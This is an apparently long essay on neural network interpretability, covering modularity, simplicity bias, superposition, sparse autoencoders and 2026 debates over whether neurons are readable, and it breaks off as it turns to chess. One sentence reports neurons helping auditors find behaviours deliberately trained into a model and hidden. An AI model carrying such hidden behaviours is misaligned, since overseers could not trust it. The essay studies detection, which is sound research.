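Engineers usually build modular systems, whose parts have many connections inside them and few between them. Modularity makes it possible to study one part at a time. Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity* points out that organisms are modular, while the products of simulated evolution usually aren't. Nadav Kashtan and Alon proposed a solution to this puzzle in 2005.

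They evolved logic circuits. If the goal stayed the same, the circuits came out tangled. Then they changed the goal every 20 generations, always keeping the same sub-goals. One goal was

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The other goal had OR in place of AND. Under this schedule the circuits became modular. A circuit with a separate part for each XOR needs only a small change when the goal switches, whereas a tangled one has to change in many places. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

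The explanation needs an environment that changes often and in just the right way, and it is unclear how many real environments do. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested an alternative that needs no environmental change. They evolved small networks with eight inputs, like the pixels of a tiny retina, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns in each half counted as objects, and the network had to detect whether both halves contained one. In 50 runs, selection depended only on correct answers. In another 50, it also favoured networks with less wiring, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, though wiring counted in only a quarter of the selections.

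They measured modularity with a standard score called Q. To compute it, a program finds the best way to divide the network into groups, then takes the share of connections that stay within a group and subtracts the share expected by chance. For example, dividing a network into two equal halves with no connections between them scores 0.5, because all of the connections stay within a half and 50% would do so by chance. After 25,000 generations, the typical Q was 0.42 with the wiring cost and 0.18 without it. With the cost, 56% of the networks handled the left and right inputs in separate modules, compared with none without it.

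The cost even improved performance. The typical network evolved with it gave the right answer for all 256 possible inputs, while the typical network evolved without it was right for 98% of them. When the task changed from "both sides" to "either side", networks evolved with the cost typically adapted in three generations, compared with 65 for the others.

Clune and colleagues also explained why selecting for performance alone had not been enough to produce modularity. They searched for good networks at every combination of connection penalty and modularity, and found perfect ones at nearly all of them. Selecting only for right answers therefore does not favour modular networks. However, the perfect networks with the lowest connection penalties were all highly modular. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, later found that penalising connections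 also leads to modules within modules, which did not evolve without the penalty even when the task had that structure.

This is good evidence that order can come from a simple pressure, with no designer and no reward for being understandable. It is more limited as evidence about legibility. In 44% of the runs with the connection cost, the network still did not separate left from right. The connection cost also raised Q on a task that can't be divided, deciding whether any four of the eight pixels were on. So modular wiring alone doesn't show that each module has a job a person could name.

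Ordinary training of neural networks doesn't penalise a network for having connections. The nearest common equivalent is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Hinton used it in his family-tree network, and it also features in later work on grokking. Chris Olah nevertheless sees biology as a useful guide to trained networks. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), which he calls a rough note to be taken with a big grain of salt, he reports finding some of Alon's gene-network patterns in networks that classify images. He also compares features that recur across networks with convergent evolution, as when bats and dolphins separately evolved echolocation. But the biologists' methods for finding patterns assume that most possible connections are missing, and in a trained network most are present.

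### Simple functions take up more room

Trained networks have another source of order, which needs neither noise nor a penalty on wiring. Many different weight settings make a network compute the same function, giving the same output for every input, and some functions are produced by far more settings than others.

A network small enough to count completely shows how uneven this is. It has two inputs, x and y, which can each be 0 or 1, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron adds a constant to its weighted inputs and gives 1 if the total is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Let each of the six weights be −1, 0 or 1, and each of the three constants −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. That makes 3⁶ × 4³ = 46,656 settings. There are 16 possible functions, because each of the four possible inputs can have the output 0 or 1. An even split would give each function 2,916 settings. The real split is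 this:

| Function | Settings for each | Share for each |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0; always 1 | 20,896 | 44.8% |
| The eight functions with one odd output out of four, such as "x and y" or "x or y" | 408 | 0.87% |
| The four functions that copy or reverse one input | 392 | 0.84% |
| XOR and its opposite | 16 | 0.03% |

A neuron whose constant outweighs its inputs gives the same output every time, so many combinations of weights and constants make the network's output independent of x and y. XOR requires all three neurons to compute functions that combine correctly. For example, the first hidden neuron can compute "x or y", the second "not both", and the output neuron "and".

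Suppose someone trains this network on three of the four cases, where the output should be 0 if both inputs are 0 and 1 if exactly one input is 1. Both OR and XOR fit these examples and differ only on the fourth case, where both inputs are 1. Of the settings that fit, 408 compute OR and 16 compute XOR, so a random one will compute OR 96% of the time. The network would therefore probably answer 1 in the fourth case. This is an inductive bias, a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. It helps if the true rule is OR but hurts if it is XOR.

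Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues built a general account on this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes with it. As gradient descent moves through the space of settings, it is more likely to reach a function that fills a large part of that space, even though it doesn't pick settings at random.

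The reason to expect common functions to be simple comes from the theory of codes. Imagine telling a colleague, who has the same network, which function you have in mind. The cheapest way is to give common functions short codewords, as Morse code does with common letters. A function with share P needs about log₂(1/P) bits. For "always 0" that is about 1 bit, and for XOR about 11.5. The length of the shortest complete description of a function *f*, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity K(*f*), therefore can't be much more than this, so

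P(*f*) ≤ 2^(c − K(*f*))

roughly, where the constant c covers the cost of describing the network itself. In a toy network c swamps everything else. With seven inputs, however, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ functions, and nearly all of them have no description much shorter than a list of their 128 outputs. A learner with no preferences would almost always end up with one of those, and on inputs it had not seen it would do no better than guessing.

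The inequality implies only that common outputs must be simple, and doesn't prove that any particular map is biased. Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue that the map of a deep network meets the conditions under which a bias should appear. In 2025, Chris Mingard and colleagues tested the idea by changing the spread of a network's starting weights to weaken its preference for simple functions. The network then generalised worse when the function to be learned was simple.

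A function that people find simple is not always common in the table. XOR is easy to state in words but very rare. Most people would call copying x simpler than "x and y", but it is slightly rarer. So a network's bias towards simplicity only roughly matches what people consider simple.

More importantly, all of this concerns which function a network computes, not how it computes it. In 160 of the settings that always give 0, all three neurons respond to their inputs. For example, one hidden neuron detects "x but not y", the other detects "y but not x", and the output neuron fires only when both do, which can't happen. The function is constant, but the network computes it in a roundabout way. Thompson's circuit also does a simple task in a complicated way, on a larger scale. Simplicity bias makes it more likely that a trained network's behaviour has a short description, but the mechanism that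 produces it might still be messy.

### The argument from compression

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a reason to expect order in the mechanism as well. The world has regularities. In their example, one can compute a pendulum's positions from an equation and a starting point instead of storing a long list of them. Training data come from the world and share its regularities. A network that only memorised the data could not handle new cases, so a network that does handle them must have captured some of the regularities, at least approximately. They conclude that structure forms inside the network as it learns to generalise, and that researchers can look for it.

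The first steps are hard to dispute. Networks can also learn data with random labels, but then they only memorise and have nothing to generalise. The last step is weak, because a network can capture a regularity without having a part that corresponds to it. Thompson's circuit distinguished high tones from low ones, yet nobody could identify a part that measured frequency. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may rely on memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb. They claim only that some networks contain real algorithms, and there is good evidence for this from small networks.

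Even if a network has learned a real algorithm, people might be unable to understand it. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the opposing view. Its strong version holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, as long as it belongs to a certain class of complexity. The weak version replaces "everything" with "most". Both versions allow people plenty of time, good explanations and tools to help their memory. A network that depends on alien concepts, defined as concepts a machine uses and nobody could translate into human terms, would refute the principle. A concept that is merely new to people doesn't count, because they might learn it.

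Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they give no arguments that the principle is true. They have also not yet defined the class of complexity it applies to, so it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample. They compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. But a person could simulate any network by hand, one multiplication at a time, and understand nothing about it. The principle requires more than the ability to simulate, and nobody has shown that human understanding is universal in the way that computation is. They take the principle seriously because research into how networks work can't get far if even the weak version is false.

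Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a more specific reason for optimism. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure, carry nearly all the information about them that matters across the room. He proposes that most of the world is like this, that everyday concepts such as "tree" are summaries of the same kind, and that very different learners will arrive at roughly the same ones because they reflect the structure of the world. If he is right, a network that predicts the world well should contain concepts that people already have.

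Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner examined the case for this in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). Their main criticism was that Wentworth's theorems fell well short of his claims. The theorems mostly describe an infinite limit, whereas trees and chairs are finite. They also do not establish that actual learners will settle on the same summaries the theorems describe. There were also few experiments. The hypothesis may still be right about many concepts, and recurring features in networks are some evidence for it. But two learners could store the same information in very different forms, and anyone trying to understand a network from its weights has to deal with the form.

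### Short is not the same as clear

Both the simplicity argument and the compression argument lead to short descriptions, and a short description is not always a help. Consider a row of cells that are each 0 or 1, and this rule for computing the next row, which mathematicians know as Rule 30:

new cell = left neighbour XOR (cell OR right neighbour)

If the row starts with a single 1 among zeros, the middle cell goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and continues in a way that looks random. Anyone can follow the rule, and following it gives the correct value for every cell. Most people would still not say that reading the rule tells them what the middle cell will do at step 1,000, because they have to run it to find out.

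A one-line program can produce a long string of ones and zeros. The string then has low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of its shortest description, but someone who has only the string may find no clue to the program. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how long the shortest description takes to find, or whether a person who found it would see why it works. A trained network could likewise have a short principle that nobody manages to extract from its weights.

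A network can also use regularities that people don't notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs of dogs so slightly that people still saw dogs, but a trained network classified them as cats. They labelled those pictures "cat", did the same for other kinds of object, and trained a new network only on these altered pictures. Although the whole training set looked mislabelled to a person, the new network classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs far better than chance. The slight changes must therefore have contained patterns that go with cats in ordinary photographs, although people neither see them nor have words for them.

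This counts against the hope that a network that generalises will do so through familiar concepts. It is weaker evidence for alien concepts in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because the patterns are regularities in pixels that researchers can isolate and measure, and people may yet learn to describe them.

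## Readable parts in large networks, from 2012 vision models to 2026 language models

Ilyas and colleagues found their unfamiliar patterns in photographs. Other researchers looked for familiar concepts inside the networks, usually by checking what activates a single neuron. In 2020 some researchers believed that most neurons in an image network had a meaning a person could state. By 2023 many had given up on interpreting single neurons, especially in language models. In late 2026 several teams reported that the neurons were fairly readable after all.

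### Neurons for faces, moods and curves

In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google trained a network on ten million still frames from YouTube videos, without labels for what they showed. After training, one neuron responded to human faces and another to cats. The face neuron alone could separate pictures with faces from other pictures with 82% accuracy, compared with about 65% for always answering "no face".

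Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar neuron for language in 2017. They trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and one of its 4,096 neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Holding this neuron at a high value made the network write favourable reviews, and holding it at a low value made it write hostile ones. The neuron therefore passed the test of interference, but this result explains only one of the network's neurons.

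Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying a whole network at this level of detail. They had spent thousands of hours on the neurons of InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014 that sorts photographs into about a thousand categories. They made three claims. The first is that networks are built from features, where a feature is a direction in a layer's activations, either one neuron or a fixed mixture of several. The second is that the weights between features form circuits that people can read. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks trained on different tasks. They followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about biological cells in 1839 and was badly wrong about the third, and they deliberately stated their own claims more strongly than they could prove.

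Olah and colleagues' best example was the curve detector. An early layer of InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. If a program adjusts an image step by step to make one of these neurons more active, the image fills with curves. The photographs that activate the neuron most contain curves at its preferred orientation. Artificial drawings of curves also activate it, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. When Olah and colleagues rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually became less active and the one for the next orientation became more active. Later neurons that use the curve detectors' output detect shapes such as circles and spirals.

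To learn how the network detects a curve, the researchers examined its weights. A neuron in this kind of network receives input from a small patch of the previous layer and repeats the same calculation at every position in the image. A cruder curve detector in an earlier layer connects to the full one through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each position in the patch. The large positive weights lie along a curve of the same shape, so the later neuron becomes active when the earlier one detects short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the later neuron.

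Olah and colleagues then set the weights of new curve detectors by hand, following this description, and the new neurons behaved much like the learned ones. This is a demanding test, because the neurons would have failed if the description had left out something essential. The researchers also found curve detectors in every serious image network they examined. However, they didn't know the role of many small weights, and they couldn't rule out that a rare second kind of image also activates the neurons.

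Anyone might have guessed that these networks would detect curves. But the same layers also contain neurons that nobody had predicted, which respond to fine texture on one side of an image patch and smooth colour on the other. They help to find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus. People lacked this concept beforehand but understood it easily once they had seen it, which gives some reassurance that humans can understand the alien concepts a network might learn.

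### A neuron for cats and cars

Some neurons were hard to interpret this way. One in a late layer of InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that it wasn't detecting something these had in common, because images adjusted to activate it showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs or shiny metal. They called such neurons polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can adjust or examine one without the others.

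A circuit for cars suggested where such neurons come from. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars from windows in the upper part of its patch and wheels in the lower part, which is as readable as the curve circuit. But Olah and colleagues found no pure car neuron in the next layer. The car neuron connected strongly to several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The researchers proposed that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which they called superposition. This uses fewer neurons and does little harm as long as dogs and cars rarely fill the same patch of a photograph.

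### More features than neurons

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic and Harvard showed that small networks do learn to store features in this way. Their toy network receives a list of numbers, x, with one number for each feature of an imaginary input. It has to pass the list through a smaller number of hidden neurons, h, and then reproduce it:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the output and the original list.

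With three features and two neurons, there seems to be room for only two of the features. But the network can give each feature a pair of activations that form three arrows at equal angles, like the logo on a Mercedes:

feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

When only feature 2 is on, the neurons have the activations −0.5 and 0.87. To read out a feature, the network multiplies these by that feature's pair and adds the results. For feature 2 this gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is right. For each of the other two it gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the two neurons have stored three features without error.

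The network makes errors when features occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both on, their arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the network reads out 0.5 for each instead of 1. If all three are on, the arrows cancel and the output is zero.

Whether overlapping helps depends on how often the features are on. If each is on half of the time, independently of the others, this overlapping arrangement has an average squared error of 0.56. A network that stored two features properly and always answered 0 for the third would do slightly better, at 0.50. If each feature is on 1% of the time, the error is 0.00015 with overlapping and 0.01 without it, so overlapping is about 65 times better. Trained toy networks followed the same pattern. When features were common, the networks kept as many as they had neurons and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, often arranged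 in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

In the example, both neurons respond to several unrelated features. The triangle works equally well when rotated by any angle, though the mixture of features in each neuron changes. If real networks were like this, knowing which features share a neuron would reveal nothing about the features. Language models seemed an obvious place to expect superposition, because most concepts are rare in ordinary text. However, the toy network's hidden neurons pass on their sums unchanged, while most real ones set negative sums to zero or do something similar, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. The toy model shows that superposition can be useful, but not that any particular large network relies on it.

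Neurons can also be polysemantic for other reasons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. For example, a network with two neurons and two features has room to give each feature its own neuron, but it could place the features along the diagonals, so that each neuron responds to both. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because it tracks one thing that the observer has no word for. A commenter gives the example of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, which can rise when two separate gases mix and also in situations that look quite different. Someone who had never heard of entropy would call a neuron that tracked it polysemantic.

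### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition was the problem, the remedy was to undo it. In the triangle example, anyone who plots the activations of the two neurons for many inputs will see them lie mostly along three arrows, and can then replace (−0.5, 0.87) with "feature 2, strength 1". A sparse autoencoder does this for thousands of neurons at once. It is a second network, trained on the recorded activations, *a*, of the first:

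f = ReLU(E*a* + c)

copy of *a* = Df

The list f is usually much longer than *a*, and each column of D is the direction of one proposed feature. Training adjusts E, c and D to make the copy as close as possible to *a* while penalising the sum of the numbers in f, so that only a few features are active at a time.

In 2023 Anthropic applied the method to a small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. Its researchers extracted more than 4,000 features from these neurons, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The neurons themselves were much harder to interpret than the features. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year, which had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons in an older model, found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic's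 *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compared explaining a network's behaviour to the problem neuroscientists face with the brain. In 2024 the company extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models, including the combination of neurons for the Golden Gate Bridge that Amodei described.

The copies were poor, however. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, considered how well a model works when the copy replaces its original activations. The usual measure is the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. He estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders at a single layer typically made a model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Following a circuit through several layers would require several autoencoders. He thought many people outside the field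 did not realise how much damage this did, perhaps partly because almost all papers reported the loss on a linear scale. On that scale, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but it is much worse because models improve quickly at the start of training and slowly later.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find the network's procedure, because whatever the copy leaves out is also part of how the network works. The researcher also chooses the length of the list. A longer list splits broad features into narrower ones, and the fit doesn't determine which list the network "really" uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) adds that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

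Sparse autoencoders also gave disappointing practical results. In January 2025 a Stanford group published AxBench, a comparison of ways to detect concepts in a model and steer its output towards them. Prompting steered the model better than sparse autoencoders did, and much simpler statistics were better at detection. Two months later Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported results on a safety task, recognising users with harmful intentions. A plain probe trained on the model's activations did very well, even on kinds of request it had not been trained on. Probes limited to a few sparse-autoencoder features did worse on those unfamiliar kinds of request.

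The team then moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described how it would work instead on problems whose solution would directly help to make advanced AI safe, and regularly measure whether the work was helping. Other researchers tried training networks with few connections, so that there would be less to work out. The poor results weakened the case that this particular method had found the right parts. They did not show that large networks lack readable parts, because a true description of a network could still do worse than a plain probe at spotting harmful requests.

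### The cat and the car again

Nick Cammarata, who helped find the car circuit, had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. In October 2026, by then at the AI startup Goodfire, he published an essay of nearly 26,000 words in which he withdrew much of the earlier interpretation. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

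Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that he and his colleagues misread the examples that convinced the field of superposition. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that a cat's face and the front of a car share. This contradicts *Zoom In*, which had ruled out a shared feature. A shared V would explain why one neuron responds to both cats and cars. It is less clear that the V fully describes what the neuron detects, because the images that activated it most also contained whiskers and shiny metal, and a V doesn't obviously explain the neuron's response to cat legs.

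His argument about the car circuit is stronger. If a network stores "car" as a combination of dog neurons, a later part of the network has to recover it from that combination, as the toy network did with feature 2 by multiplying and adding, but Cammarata reports that no later part does. He thinks the connections from the car neuron to the dog neurons were ordinary generalisation and composition, with nothing hidden in them. The car circuit was the only one of its kind that he and Olah had shown, and to his knowledge nobody has published another.

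Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with techniques engineers have found since 2014 to help deep layers learn better, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret. He blames faults in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look even worse. In the retrained network, he judges 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. He calls it the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands.

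Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is a good test because the two explanations predict different things for a small network. Under superposition, a shortage of neurons should force unrelated features to share neurons. Cammarata found instead that neurons in small networks covered broader concepts. One neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had neurons for particular kinds. The evidence would be stronger if the people judging the neurons hadn't known the sizes of the networks.

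Many neurons still respond to an odd assortment of things. Cammarata explains most of these by a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron, as it develops during training, starts responding to new things related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". Later it also detected "diy", which contains them, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but a researcher who saw only the finished neuron, active for "iy" and "do it yourself", would have taken it for an arbitrary mixture.

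If this is right, Jacob's point about history applies to neurons. We can explain the odd assortment of things a neuron responds to by following its training, as we can explain the odd route of a nerve by following evolution, even without a rule that would have predicted it. In another training run, the offshoot might have grown somewhere else. Cammarata's neurons would then do well on the test of predicting responses to new inputs and perhaps less well on the test of repeating the training.

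### Neurons in current language models

Neurons in most current language models are slightly more complicated than those in InceptionV1. As *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets out, each has three lists of weights. Two of them read the input and give two sums, called g (for gate) and u. The activation is

SiLU(g) × u

where SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u = −2 it is about −5.7. And if g = −3, it is close to zero whatever u does, within reason. Such a neuron can therefore be strongly active in two ways, positive and negative, and Cammarata calls each of these a pole. The third list of weights determines what the neuron adds to the model's later calculations.

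In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models.

He warns against taking the 90% too literally, because it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation still counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have unrelated jobs, but in many of those cases the next word turned out to be "boat". The tool had used only the text before each word, so it missed the connection. Better tools may find a single job where earlier ones found several. The danger is that a determined reader can find a connection between almost any two things.

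Cammarata's colleagues addressed that danger by testing whether their descriptions predicted anything. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each layer's neurons into many small groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. In this model the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in each layer. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

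This matters because weak activations are the hardest to describe. Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe what it is doing. They then sorted each neuron's strong activations by circuit, meaning the earlier parts of the model that drove the neuron and the later parts that used its output. Most neurons had a single kind of use, or one that far outweighed the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second use for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

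AI agents wrote each description by running experiments on a neuron and summarizing the results in ordinary language. Another model, which saw only the description, then predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, with 95% accuracy. However, the passages in which the neuron did not fire were random text. It is fairly easy to tell a passage about Colorado from random text, but it would be harder to tell it from a passage about Utah.

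A tougher test is to simulate the neuron from its description. Switching off a neuron makes the model's predictions a little worse. For passages where the neuron fired strongly, Tigges and colleagues had a model use the description to guess its activation at each token, then replaced the real values with these guesses. The guesses repaired 73% of the damage they could have repaired. In a third test, a model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. On this evidence, a short description captures most of what a neuron contributes when it is strongly active.

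### What a neuron adds

Two researchers at Anthropic instead studied what neurons do to the output. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running list of numbers that later layers take as input. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, multiplied by its activation. A neuron might therefore have only one effect even if many unrelated things activate it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that is active both when the prompt is about a password-cracking program and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, tradition names John as the author of the Gospel, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by the topics that activate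 it, and an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which earlier researchers had doubted. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly stood for things related to the fact, so the storage was spread out but still readable.

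Their results and Cammarata's support each other, although they counted different things. Cammarata found one main job for most poles by looking at what activates them, while the "John" neuron has two unrelated causes and one effect. To read a network, a person would have to know both what activates each neuron and what effect it has.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. Chosen neurons detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had found a similar shortfall with sparse autoencoders. For steering, neurons matched trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model and hidden. Using neurons also requires no training beyond that of the model itself.

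### Objections

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford, who worked on AxBench, said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda, whose DeepMind team had changed its strategy the year before, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

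Potts spoke before Tigges and colleagues published their tests, which make "hunch" too harsh a word for the claims about neurons. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because they measure different things. Someone may be able to label nine out of ten neurons but explain almost nothing that the model does with them.

Tigges and colleagues had measured how many neurons matter in only one model. The group inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counting how many neurons each had to keep to hold the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

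| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For a person trying to follow a calculation, the number of neurons matters more than the share. At one minute per neuron and forty hours a week, a person would need more than two years to go through 286,000 neurons, and would end up with an account of a single token. AI agents could go through them much faster, but somebody would still have to turn their notes into an explanation a person can hold in mind.

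This comparison is somewhat unfair because it covers everything the model does at that token, and a particular behaviour can need far fewer neurons. In November 2025, researchers at the AI lab Transluce found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects.

inneratom-ai also found reasons to discount the 92.2%. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched, because the model uses it for every token. If that expert counts as well, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% when all the neurons compete in a single ranking. Neurons in experts also look unusually selective, and in two other models much of this came from the router. It sends similar tokens to the same expert, so the neurons there see only a narrow range of text. When the group sorted the tokens by a simple statistical method instead, the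 neurons looked almost as selective. They have not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

The choice of text also matters, because a description that works on ordinary text may fail on exactly the inputs that cause trouble. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a LessWrong writer called testingthewaters points out that people want to understand networks largely to predict what they will do in new situations. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, rare tokens known to confuse models, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and puzzles whose pattern the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron's description could be an approximation of the kind Smolensky had in mind, and it would be useful to know where it stops working.

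### From labels to a procedure

In July 2026, Anthropic published a different kind of finding, about how a whole model divides up its work. *A global workspace in language models* and the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a small set of patterns in the company's model Claude, called the J-space, which contains things the model can put into words and reason with. They compare the J-space to the small part of the brain's activity that people are aware of. People can report a plan to buy groceries, for instance, but not the adjustments that keep them upright.

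According to the company's summary, reposted as *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still held normal conversations but lost what they call its higher-order cognitive functions. J-space patterns are smaller in magnitude than others in the model, so magnitude is a poor guide to a pattern's importance.

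This comes closer to a principle than a list of neurons does, because it briefly describes how the whole model is organised, and interfering with the model changes its behaviour as that description implies. But it identifies where some of the reasoning takes place without giving the steps. Most of what a language model does, including using grammar, writing fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space at all.

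Labels for neurons also leave out the steps a network takes to reach its answer. XCON's makers had the same difficulty with their readable rules, but a language model has far more neurons than XCON had rules, and each neuron's effect on the answer depends on which others are active. Yang and colleagues' account of the ABA puzzles is a better example of the explanation needed, because it describes what each group of attention heads passes to the next.

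Olah and colleagues wrote the weights for curve detectors by hand, using their own description of how the detectors work. The same test for a whole network would be to write all its weights from the labels given to its parts and see whether it still recognised photographs. This would probably be hard. GPT-6 Astra did badly when it wrote a network to recognise handwritten digits, a much simpler task, though it had no trained network to copy.

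## Chess played by hand-written and by learned evaluation

Programmers spent decades developing good written rules for evaluating chess positions, whereas they have no such rules for recognizing handwritten digits. Neural networks later learned to evaluate chess positions too, and one leading program, Stockfish, contained both kinds of evaluation for three years. Chess is therefore the closest thing to a controlled comparison between designed and learned systems.

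### Search and evaluation

A traditional chess program has two main parts, a search and an evaluation. The search tries possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. It can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops somewhere and uses the evaluation, a function that gives any position a score. A positive score means White is better off.

Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black can reach a position with a score of +3 or one with −1. After B, Black can reach +1 or +0.5. Black will pick the lower score each time, so A is worth −1, B is worth +0.5, and White should play B. If the program looks at B first, it can stop examining A as soon as it finds the reply worth −1, because A can no longer score higher than B. This shortcut, called alpha-beta search, lets a program look much further ahead in the same time.

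### Stockfish's hand-written terms

Stockfish's evaluation used to be a sum of separate terms. In code that a University of Vermont page reproduces, most of the terms for the middle game are White's figure minus Black's:

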